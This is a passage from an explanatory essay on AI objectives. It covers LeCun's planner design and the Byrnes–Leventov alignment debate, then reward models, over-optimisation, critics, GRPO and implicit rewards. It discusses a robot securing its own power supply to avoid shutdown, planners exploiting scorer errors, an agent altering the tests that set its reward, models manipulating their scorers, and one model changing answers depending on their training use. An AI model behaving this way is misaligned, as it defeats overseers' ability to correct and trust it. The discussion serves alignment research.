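Yann LeCun, who worked on both V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel, has proposed a much larger system around a planner of this kind. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes its six modules: a perception system, a world model, a short-term memory, an actor that proposes actions, a configurator that prepares the other modules for a task, and a cost module.

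The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the robot or a broken rule. Engineers write it into the system, and learning cannot change it. The critic is a network that learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The system's ultimate goal is to keep the intrinsic cost low over the long run.

The critic matters because a world model can predict only a limited distance ahead. Suppose a robot's intrinsic cost rises when its battery runs out. The planner can't predict this several hours ahead, but a critic that has learned that a low charge leads to a high cost later can make the robot recharge. If engineers replaced the intrinsic cost, they would also have to retrain the critic, as with AlphaZero's value network.

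LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University in April, presented a version of the design for his company AMI Labs. It has a task objective, which scores the predicted final state, and guardrail objectives, which score the predicted states along the way. One way to write this is

total cost = task cost of the final state + the sum of guardrail costs at each step

For example, a robot carrying a cup could take a short path that passes too close to a person, or a longer path around them. The short path has the lower task cost, but if its guardrail cost is large enough, the longer path has the lower total cost.

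The planner would also work at several levels. In LeCun's example, someone in an office in New York wants to go to Paris. The top level tries to reduce the distance to Paris and gives the level below it the sub-goal of reaching the airport. That level produces steps such as going down to the street and getting a taxi.

LeCun lists "controllable and safe" among the properties of the systems AMI Labs aims to build. The reasoning is that people could control such a system through the objectives they give it, because it would search for actions that serve those objectives, subject to the guardrails. A new task objective would take effect the next time the system planned. A language-model agent, by contrast, follows its instructions because training has made this likely.

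Only part of this architecture exists. V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel demonstrate the world model, the search and a replaceable task objective, over short periods and in simple settings. Neither has an intrinsic cost, a critic or a configurator, and people supply V-JEPA 2's sub-goals. V-JEPA 2's nearest equivalent to a guardrail is a limit of about 13 centimetres on each movement, which the researchers set because the training data contained few larger movements. In 2022, Meta AI said that researchers still had to work out how to train the critic and build the configurator, and LeCun called the complete architecture a "long-term vision" in his 2026 slides.

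The intrinsic cost would be close to a final goal in Bostrom's sense, because it would be permanent and everything else would serve it. A task objective fits that description less well, because it is easy to replace and lasts only as long as the task.

### Byrnes's objection

The claim of control therefore depends heavily on what the intrinsic cost contains. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts that this design might lead to controllable and kind AI, but objects that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would give us strong reason to expect this.

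LeCun suggested in his 2022 paper that the cost might include hunger, pain and curiosity. In a robot, hunger could mean a low battery. If the robot predicts that people may refuse to recharge it, it can lower its expected cost by securing its own power supply. Byrnes argues that removing hunger and pain from the list wouldn't solve the problem, because curiosity may be essential for learning. Many useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, also create reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

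The paper also suggested social drives, such as enjoying human company and disliking human pain, but didn't explain how to program them. Byrnes therefore worked through one possible method. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. A network learns to predict a weighted average of these ratings, and engineers then freeze the network and put it in the cost module.

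With this cost, a robot could get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin, so that they feel no pain and thank it constantly. Byrnes sees no strong reason to expect the robot not to do something like this, though he doesn't claim it would do exactly this.

Planning makes the problem worse. The frozen network will be wrong about some unusual scenes, and the critic will be wrong about some unusual plans. Suppose the critic is roughly right about 999 plans but gives a terrible one the lowest cost. A system that picked plans at random would almost never choose the terrible plan, but a system that searches for the lowest cost will choose it whenever the search finds it. Developers face a similar problem when they use a learned score to select a language model's outputs. Researchers trained a separate program to find KataGo's errors, but here the system's own planner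 would find them.

V-JEPA 2 has no critic, but its planner can exploit errors in the world model in the same way. The model may have misjudged the effect of the action that scores best among 800 candidates. The robot then usually misses the cup, takes another image and tries again. Retrying works because the movements are small and the robot can correct most of its mistakes. It would help much less with the systems that concern Byrnes, which could invent new technology and act on plans unlike anything in their training.

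One possible remedy is to penalise unfamiliar plans. Byrnes thinks this idea may have some merit, but expects simple versions to stop the system from learning new things or doing research.

### A proposed modification

In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, Roman Leventov (2023) replied that extra components might make the design safer. One is an "Altruism Controller", which would track how much each part of the cost contributes to the system's plans. For example, saving power might normally determine how a robot moves its arm, while people's happiness determines its plan for the day. If the robot then produced a plan for the day that mainly served to keep its battery full, the controller would detect the change and make the system reconsider the plan.

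Leventov also proposed adding parts to the critic to judge whether a plan meets human standards in fields such as ethics and science. He acknowledged that people disagree about these standards, that the controller could fail and that a robot might tamper with it. He argued that no other practical approach to alignment offers a proof of safety either.

Byrnes answered that he had no idea how to program a component that judges whether a plan is good philosophy or good physics, even if only one person's opinion counted. Leventov further proposed training the system on the outputs of a language model that acts as a good example.

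The Altruism Controller would be useful if it failed in different situations from the critic, since a bad plan would then have to pass both. But Leventov suggests that a network might learn the controller's statistics, and the controller could then have blind spots of its own. If the planner also received the controller's verdicts as part of its cost, it would search for plans that satisfy both components, including plans that both misjudge. The reply gives reasons to think the design can improve, but it doesn't supply the missing intrinsic cost.

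### A fixed cost that reads changing features

In the discussion under his post, Byrnes says this kind of design gives engineers more ways to intervene than a single undivided network would. They know which part is the world model and which is the critic, where each sits in memory and how each one learns, even if nobody can interpret the numbers inside. A commenter objected that the labels could be misleading, because the actor and the critic may each develop their own knowledge of the world, and information about values may leak into the world model.

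Another commenter pointed out that the intrinsic cost would receive the world model's internal representation of a scene instead of raw video. This might make the cost less sensitive to strange textures in an image, but people would have to label internal states that they can't easily interpret. If someone nearby is physically comfortable but distressed, the right label may depend on which fact the representation encodes.

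Byrnes also noticed that the design's intrinsic cost is supposed to stay fixed while the world model keeps learning, and that these conflict. Suppose the cost adds a penalty whenever a certain number in the representation is high, because that number currently tracks human pain. After more learning, the same number might track loud noise. The cost module would be unchanged, but the system would now avoid loud noise instead of human pain. Guardrails would have the same weakness if they used the same representation.

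Some costs would avoid this problem. An engineer can connect a battery gauge or a force sensor directly to the cost module, so the meaning of the reading doesn't depend on what the world model has learned. Successor features have the same advantage if a developer defines them by hand, for example by counting coins with a sensor. But no sensor measures whether a person is content or has agreed to something, so costs that refer to these things must rely on learned features.

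Leventov's answer was to make the world model learn slowly enough for people and the rest of the system to keep up. He suggested that its higher levels might have to stay almost unchanged over any five-year period. That would help keep the meaning of the cost stable, but LeCun's lecture defines intelligence as fast adaptation to new situations, and by that definition the system would be much less intelligent.

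## Reward models and what happens when outputs are chosen by score

LeCun's design needs a cost function that reflects how people feel about what a robot does, and no sensor can supply one. Developers of language models already have a learned substitute, the reward model. They use its scores either to choose among a language model's outputs or to train the language model itself.

### From comparisons to scores

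A reward model learns from comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two replies and a record of which reply a judge preferred. Developers usually start from a trained language model and add an output that gives a single number, the score r, for a prompt and a reply. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the standard link between scores and judgements, a rule that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

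P(the judge prefers reply 1) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

If reply 1 scores 2 and reply 2 scores 1, the predicted chance that the judge prefers reply 1 is 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to reduce the penalty log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)), averaged over all the comparisons. The penalty for a comparison is 0.31 if the preferred reply scores 1 point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower.

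Only differences between scores matter. Adding 10 to every reply's score changes none of the predictions, so a score of zero has no special meaning. The size of a difference is also easy to misread as strength of preference. If 60% of judges prefer reply 1, the best-fitting difference is about 0.4, whether those judges think it slightly better or far better.

A reward model predicts how judges will judge an output, which can differ from how good the output is. If judges don't check references and tend to prefer an answer with an invented source to one that admits uncertainty, a reward model that scores the answer with the invented source higher is predicting correctly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, cite the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

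### Rubrics and automatic checks

Reward models can misjudge requirements that an ordinary program could check. RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, includes instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", and the model has to pick the one reply out of four that obeys. The model with the best overall score in Malik and colleagues' results picked correctly in 66% of these cases, compared with 97% of the safety cases. The researchers sorted the replies for the test using short programs, which can check for a letter without error.

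Developers also use automatic checks as reward in training, either instead of a learned reward model or alongside one. Guo and colleagues used programs that checked whether a secret appeared in a response, and AlphaProof learned from proofs that Lean could verify. What such a check tests for doesn't depend on what a network has learned, but it covers only what the programmer thought to test. For example, an empty reply would pass a check that the letter u is absent. Malik and colleagues therefore also read the replies that passed, to make sure that obeying the instruction hadn't spoiled them.

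A language model can judge an answer against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. For the safety part of the benchmark, Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o judge replies against a different rubric for each type of request, then checked every example by hand. Language models can also judge without a detailed rubric. When the researchers prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as a judge, it got 90% of the mathematics cases right, compared with 78% for the reward model that did best overall.

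A rubric resembles a prompted goal because a developer can replace it by editing text. It also has the same weakness, since a model has to interpret that text. If a rubric asks for "a clear explanation", the grading model determines what counts as clear.

### Two uses of a score

In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n replies to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The language model's weights don't change. A developer who wants shorter answers can install a reward model that favours them, and the change takes effect from the next reply.

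The alternative is to use the scores as reward in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely. The developer can then release the language model without the reward model. The released system has no separate scorer to inspect or replace, and changing its preferences takes a new instruction or more training. A reward model used to select outputs therefore meets the tests of being separate and replaceable much better than one used only in training, even if both are the same network.

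### The ideal result of tuning

When developers tune a language model with a reward model, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the reference model, which is the language model before tuning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give the standard objective. For a single prompt, with y for a reply, training tries to maximise

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

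Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over replies y from π, and it is zero only if the two models give every reply the same probability.

The best possible π has a simple form. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

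where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second can't be positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The ideal tuned model therefore gives each reply a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β).

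Suppose there are three possible replies, and the reward model prefers the one that the reference model is least likely to write.

| | Reference probability | Reward | Weight at β = 1 | Tuned probability, β = 1 | Tuned probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Reply B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Reply C | 0.1 | 3 | 2.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

With β at 1, C becomes the most likely reply, but A is still more likely than B even though B has the higher reward. With β at 0.5, the reward outweighs the reference probability. A reply with a reference probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its reward, because the formula multiplies the two factors.

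In theory, the reference model supplies the knowledge of which replies are plausible, and the reward separately supplies the preference among them. Reversing the rewards to (3, 1, 0) while keeping the same reference model gives A a probability of 0.96. This is like changing the utilities in the apples-and-coins system, except that the reference model's probabilities still affect the result.

In practice, the tuned model is a single network that training only moves towards π*. The formula describes its ideal behaviour and doesn't imply that it has separate parts for π_ref and r. Each factor also mixes knowledge and preference. A reference model already favours some kinds of answer, and a reward model needs a good deal of knowledge to score a proof or a medical answer.

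### What a reward model inherits

Because a reward model usually starts as a language model, it may keep preferences that its human judges never expressed. Christian, Thompson and colleagues tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), using ten leading reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to each of 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers then compared the scores of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", with those of words for communion, or closeness to others, such as "love".

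The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On average, the top ten answers from Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. In one earlier comparison, a developer had trained a reward model of each kind on the same judgements. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

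Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original language models, which had not yet been trained to score replies. One of their methods inverts the tuning formula to infer a reward from two models. If a model π₂ were a tuned version of a model π₁, its reward would be β·log(π₂/π₁) plus a constant. The researchers treated Llama as a tuned version of Gemma and gave little weight to words that neither model would write. In the resulting scores, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last. Llama is not actually a tuned version of Gemma, so the implied reward summarises a difference between the two models, and neither contains a part that computes it.

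Training on more comparisons can weaken the inheritance. The researchers trained pairs of reward models on identical data, one from Llama and one from Gemma. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more in their set-up. Reward models based on Qwen, Alibaba's model, still showed a gap after 100,000. The gap was also large in an existing pair trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because that pair's training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

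One-word answers are a narrow test, though Christian and colleagues cite similar patterns in somewhat longer answers. The results still show that a set of human judgements doesn't fully determine which answers a reward model will score higher.

### Good judges and good teachers

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. To test how well that accuracy predicts usefulness, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 replies on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Scores on RewardBench 2 predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87.

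The benchmark score was a much poorer guide to how well a reward model would work in training. The researchers used 17 of the reward models to tune a language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised its average to about 60. Some of the highest-scoring ones often failed to improve it, because they had started from a different language model than the one being trained. Performance also fell if a reward model had learned from a different kind of prompt.

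*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can adapt to individual preferences, reports weaker correlations between benchmark rankings and rankings in use, even when reward models are used to select outputs. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-n selection and 0.37 with their ranking in reinforcement learning, where 1 would mean the same order. For two older benchmarks, the correlations were at most 0.15. A strong correlation on one set of tasks may therefore not carry over to another.

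Accuracy measures only whether the reward model puts replies in the right order. Best-of-n depends only on this order, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are for the replies that the language model is likely to write. If these replies all get nearly the same score, training gets little signal from them, even if their order is right.

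Razin and colleagues measure this by the variance of the scores. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold, other things being equal.

In the main experiment, a strong reward model served as the true reward. The researchers squeezed its scores together without changing their order, which gave a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.11. Learned reward models ranked only 59% to 66% of the language model's replies correctly, but they had variances from 0.31 to 0.63 and improved the language model faster than the perfectly accurate one did. In the first couple of passes through the data, one even worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off and could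 reverse. High variance isn't enough on its own either. Another reward model had the highest variance but poor accuracy, and the language model learned to score well on it without improving as much by the true reward.

The best reward model for training also differed from one language model to another. How well a reward model works therefore depends on which system is learning from it, which is not true of the rules of chess.

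### A planner for a hospital

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, question whether an objective inside a system is the system's goal. Their hypothetical example is software that plans a hospital's operations. It generates N plans with a language model, uses a classifier to estimate how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

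Belrose and Pope argue that the software's behaviour depends on both what the language model tends to propose and how the classifier scores it, so the presence of an explicit objective and a search is not enough to show that the software's goal is to avoid lawsuits. They compare the scores to evidence that updates a prior belief. The tuning formula has the same structure, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. If the language model nearly always proposes ordinary operations, a modest search will usually return an ordinary operation with a few extra precautions.

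They also expect that, as N grows, the best-scoring plan would be an odd one, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. The classifier learned from past plans that did or didn't lead to lawsuits, so it would respond to simple features such as references to checks and cleaning, which the plan would exploit. They don't expect a plan to blackmail the hospital's administrator into cancelling all surgery, or to hack the server and change the scores.

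The argument separates the label from the behaviour well. Never operating isn't a sensible way for software to keep lawsuits few, since a patient who needed the operation could sue. The comparison with an update fits a large search less well. Suppose the language model proposes a strange plan once in 1,000 attempts, and the classifier gives that plan the best score. With N at 10, there is a 1% chance that the plan appears and wins. With N at 10,000, it is almost certain to win, and what the language model usually proposes no longer limits the choice.

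Only a plan with zero probability can never be selected, however large N is, and a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. In practice, N is limited, and a plan with a probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly not turn up in a million attempts.

Belrose and Pope agree with Byrnes that a strong search finds a scorer's mistakes, but they expect the mistakes to be absurd rather than cunning. That expectation is reasonable for their classifier but less reassuring for a reward model that has learned to score many kinds of detailed plans. Even an absurd mistake, such as choosing a plan to clean instead of operating, could be fatal for a patient.

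### Over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when replies are selected more and more strongly for a learned score. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It judged 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these judgements. They then selected the replies with the highest proxy scores and scored them with the gold model. As selection became stronger, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern called over-optimisation.

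The curves depend on d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

- For best-of-n selection, gold score = d(a − b·d).
- For reinforcement learning, gold score = d(a − b·log d).

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly with n. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, for example, the gold score would be 0.99 when choosing from 16 replies, peak at 1.25 with about 1,400, and fall to 1.16 with 60,000.

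Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results with up to 1,000 replies and confirmed its prediction for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparisons both reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Penalising divergence from the starting model worked much like stopping training early, and didn't give a better gold score at the same distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

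Random errors in the scores explain only part of the pattern. If the proxy score were the gold score plus well-behaved noise, stronger selection would raise the gold score by less than the proxy predicted, but would never lower it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length has stopped helping.

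Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on preferences. The trained models' quality, as judged by GPT-4, followed the same kind of curve as in reinforcement learning. Correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

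A newer result explains how the amount of data limits the useful amount of selection. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the task as choosing among replies whose true quality follows a bell curve. They prove that the average gain can't exceed

s·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where s is the spread in quality, K is the allowed divergence and M is the number of comparisons. The constant p is the share of all replies that could answer a given prompt. Suppose M is 300,000 and p is 0.001. With K at 2, the limit is 2s, and allowing more divergence would raise it. With K at 10, the limit is about 3.6s, and the data now determine it, so increasing K further can't help. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to about 4.2s.

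Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and for each proxy found the highest gold score they could reach by selecting from up to 8,192 replies. These peaks grew roughly with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, neither this nor growth in proportion to log M fitted clearly better, but for the larger ones the square root did. The pattern also held when they added noise to the judgements, and when they reweighted replies by the tuning formula instead of picking the best one.

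These experiments support Belrose and Pope's claim that a system selecting for a score can drift away from what the score was meant to measure. They also show that moderate selection usually brings real improvement before that happens, so an imperfect learned score can still be useful. However, neither gold model is a person, and Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out any gap between what judges choose and what they want.

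### When the proposer learns from the scorer

In the hospital planner, the language model that proposes the plans never changes. If the hospital also trained it on the classifier's scores, its habits would no longer limit the plans independently of the classifier.

The tuning formula shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose developers tune a model with β at 1, take the result as the new reference model and tune again with the same reward model. After k rounds, the ideal probabilities are proportional to π_ref·exp(k·r/β), where π_ref is the original reference model. Two rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one at β = 0.5, so the probability of reply C rises from 0.62 after one round to 0.95 after two. If there is also a fourth reply with a reference probability of one in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 10, its probability is still below 1% after one round but about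 92% after two.

Reinforcement learning can compound in a similar way when nothing keeps the model close to the original. Gao and colleagues observe that best-of-n searches near the starting model, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model the previous step produced. Reinforcement learning can therefore reach replies that the original model would almost never write. One remedy is to collect new judgements after each round and train a new reward model on them. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance d into k such rounds raises the final gold score by b·d·log k.

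The hospital's classifier scores a plan before anyone carries it out, so a plan to hack the server would win only if its description happened to score well. But an agent in training often receives its reward after it has acted. If it changes the tests that determine its reward, it can get a high score even though no grader would have approved the plan. Belrose and Pope's reason for dismissing such plans doesn't cover this case.

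A capable model might also manipulate its scorer deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones. In Lynch and colleagues' labelling experiment, Claude Mythos Preview changed its answers depending on how developers would use them in training, which gives some reason to take the warning seriously. But the model was acting as a judge in that experiment, not trying to raise its own score.

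Belrose and Pope acknowledge that a search process arising inside a network would be more complicated than their planner. They argue that it would still use scores to select among computations, and that any further biases would only push behaviour further from the score. This is plausible for a fixed proposer and a weak search. Repeated training against one scorer is more likely to push behaviour towards the score, because the replies that score highest come to dominate. The hospital's language model would then propose cleaning instead of surgery without being asked for thousands of plans, and would continue to do so after the hospital removed the classifier.

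## Critics, and what a trained model keeps of its scorers

Developers usually release a language model without its scorers, so any lasting effect of the scores has to be in the model's weights. Many training methods use a critic to help turn the scores into changes to those weights.

### How a critic assigns credit

The reward for a written answer often comes only at the end, when a checking program or a reward model scores the whole text. The answer may be thousands of tokens long, and the final score doesn't show which tokens helped. A critic estimates at each point how well the answer is likely to turn out.

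Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, define the advantage of an action as the return the model can expect after taking it, minus the return it can expect on average from the same point. A critic gives a quick estimate of this after a single step:

advantage ≈ r + γV(next) − V(now)

Suppose a model is solving a mathematics problem and the critic estimates its chance of success at 0.4. The model writes a useful line, and the estimate rises to 0.7. No reward has arrived, so r is 0, and with γ = 1 the advantage is 0 + 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3. Training makes that line more likely in similar situations, although nothing has checked the answer yet.

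Now suppose the next line contains a slip that lowers the estimate to 0.6, and the last line recovers and earns a reward of 1. The value after the end is zero, so the three estimates are +0.3, −0.1 and +0.4. Developers often blend each estimate with the later ones, multiplying by a factor λ for every step of distance. For the first line, this gives:

| λ | Advantage of the first line |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
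| 0.5 | 0.30 − 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.60 |

With λ at 1, the critic's later estimates cancel out and leave the actual reward minus its first estimate, 1 − 0.4.

The choice of λ therefore determines how much the critic's errors can bias training. Suppose λ is 1 and the critic's estimate at the start is 0.9 instead of 0.4. The error subtracts an extra 0.5 whichever line the model writes. Because the probabilities of the possible lines must add up to 1, subtracting the same amount for every line doesn't change the average update, though it does make training noisier.

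With λ at 0, the critic's errors don't cancel. If the critic overrates any answer with a diagram, the line that adds the diagram gets a positive advantage even when the answer is wrong, and a later line gets a negative one. Shen and colleagues describe the choice of λ as a trade-off, because low values make the estimates less noisy but more affected by the critic's errors.

The critic makes the same kind of prediction as AlphaZero's value network. AlphaZero's search uses that network to choose moves, but during training a language model's critic affects only how the weights change after the model has written its response.

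### Training without a critic

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the standard method for training language models on reward, uses a critic. According to *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the critic is typically about as large as the language model and is unnecessary for this kind of training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic and replaces its estimate with the average score of several answers the model writes to the same prompt.

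Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5, so the differences from the mean are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. GRPO divides these by the standard deviation of the scores, also 0.5 here, to get advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage.

Removing the critic cuts memory use by about half, according to *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It also avoids the out-of-date estimates that a critic gives when it falls behind a quickly improving policy.

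Without a critic, GRPO assigns credit less precisely. In the earlier example, the critic gave the slip −0.1, whereas GRPO would reinforce it along with the rest of the correct answer. If all four answers get the same score, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives some prompts more weight than others. If only one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, compared with 1 for a correct answer when half are correct. *Beyond Binary* (2026), which studies rewards for writing code, therefore leaves out the division by default, and the two advantages become 0.94 and 0.5.

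The mean of 0.5 is itself a value estimate for one prompt and one version of the model, and the training program uses it only for that update. A developer who uses GRPO with automatically checked problems may never train a critic or a reward model. The only scorer is then a program that compares answers, and the value estimates are averages of its scores.

### Scorers that stay in use

Most developers release only the policy, because the critic, the reward model, the checking programs and the reference model play no part in writing a reply. Exceptions include best-of-n selection and value-guided generation, in which a value model scores unfinished text and so influences the answer as the language model writes it.

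*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) describes two ways to do this. In the first, the value model rates only the language model's few most likely next tokens. The second works with longer blocks of text. The language model writes, say, four continuations of each of four unfinished answers, the value model ranks the resulting 16 texts, and the program keeps the best four. This repeats until the answers are complete.

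The gains can be large on problems with clear answers. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) used a value model with 1.5 billion parameters. With a budget of 64 generations, the value model helped a 14-billion-parameter model match DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. The project also released its 2.5 million reasoning traces.

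Such a system is built much like AlphaZero, with a language model in place of the move probabilities. An engineer can inspect, remove or replace the value model without changing the language model's weights. But the value model's forecasts are specific to the language model that writes the answers and the checker that judges them. An engineer would probably have to train a new value model to make the search favour short answers or work with a very different language model.

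### Signals inside the network

A model released without a critic may still estimate internally how well its answer is going. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would be correct. The probes predicted about as well using less than 1% of the numbers that make up that state as they did using all of them. The researchers call the numbers in this small subset "value neurons".

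Xu and colleagues also looked for signs of the one-step advantage. To measure the true chance of success after each paragraph, they had the model finish the answer several times from that point. A second small set of neurons tracked sudden changes in this chance. In one example, a neuron's activity peaked when the model found the key step in a problem it had seemed unlikely to solve. In another, the activity dipped at the paragraph where the logic went wrong. They call these "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards.

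Before the model starts to answer, the value signal is fairly weak. Across four models and two sets of questions, it averaged 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Question length alone scored 0.62. By the end of an answer, the signal was mostly above 0.8.

These neurons don't have to be left over from a critic. They appear in general instruction-following models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two reasoning models trained separately from the same base model shared far more of these neurons than chance would predict, which may be because the neurons come from the base model. A network that predicts text well may need to distinguish a promising solution from a hopeless one, since the two continue differently.

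To test whether the signal also steers the model, Xu and colleagues set 1% of the neurons in one layer to zero and measured how many problems a model with 7 billion parameters could still solve. The averages over four layers were:

| Neurons set to zero | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% |
| Neurons that best predict the next token | 76.4% |
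| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a method for finding important parts | 65.8% |

Removing the value neurons mostly damaged reasoning. When the researchers removed them from one layer, accuracy on one test of factual recall rose from 42.6% to 46.2%, and on another it fell from 27.2% to 24.2%.

The experiment is good evidence that these neurons matter for reasoning, but the reason may not be that they estimate success. Some value neurons may also be among the most active in the network, and removing very active neurons could disrupt many processes at once. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call their evidence preliminary. A more informative experiment would change the estimate without destroying it. If lowering the estimate made the model abandon a sound solution, or raising it made the model persist with a hopeless one, that would show that the estimate affects how the model works on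 a problem.

In another test, the researchers had a model write four versions of each next paragraph, used the dopamine neurons to pick one, and continued from there. Accuracy averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for picking at random. The neurons evidently carry useful information, but an outside program read the signal and acted on it, so the result doesn't show whether a model uses the signal when it writes alone.

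A steering signal also wouldn't amount to a goal. A student who senses that a proof is failing may try another approach, but that sense doesn't explain why the student is taking the exam.

### The reward implied by tuning

Christian and colleagues compared Llama with Gemma by running the formula for an ideally tuned model backwards, which gives each reply a reward of

r(y) = β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant

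where π is the tuned model and π_ref the reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method from 2023, uses the same inversion to avoid training a separate reward model. It puts the formula into the Bradley–Terry rule for predicting which of two replies a judge will prefer. The constant is the same for both replies, so it cancels, and training adjusts the language model's own probabilities to fit the judgements.

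Suppose β is 1 and training has raised the probability of the preferred reply from 0.02 to 0.04 and lowered the probability of the other reply from 0.03 to 0.015. The rewards are then log 2 and −log 2, or about 0.69 and −0.69. They differ by about 1.39, so the model predicts that a judge would prefer the first reply 80% of the time.

Researchers call β·log(π/π_ref) the implicit reward. The formula applies to any two language models that give every reply some probability, so the name is not evidence that the network contains a reward model. If a developer trained a model only on text in capital letters, its implicit reward would favour capital letters, even though nobody had expressed a preference for them.

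The implicit reward also depends on the reference model. If a network gives a reply a probability of 0.04, the implicit reward is +0.69 against a reference probability of 0.02 and −0.69 against one of 0.08. The network is the same in both cases, so the implicit reward describes a comparison and can't be part of the network. A released model normally runs without the reference model, and computing the ratio of the two probabilities isn't necessary for writing a reply.

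Xu and colleagues tried using the implicit reward to guide reasoning, scoring each candidate paragraph by the difference in its log probability between a trained model and its base model. Average accuracy was 63.5%, slightly worse than picking at random. This is a reason not to treat the score as a model's estimate of how good its own steps are, though it doesn't refute the formula, which describes an ideally tuned model and whole replies.

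### A model that aims to please its scorers

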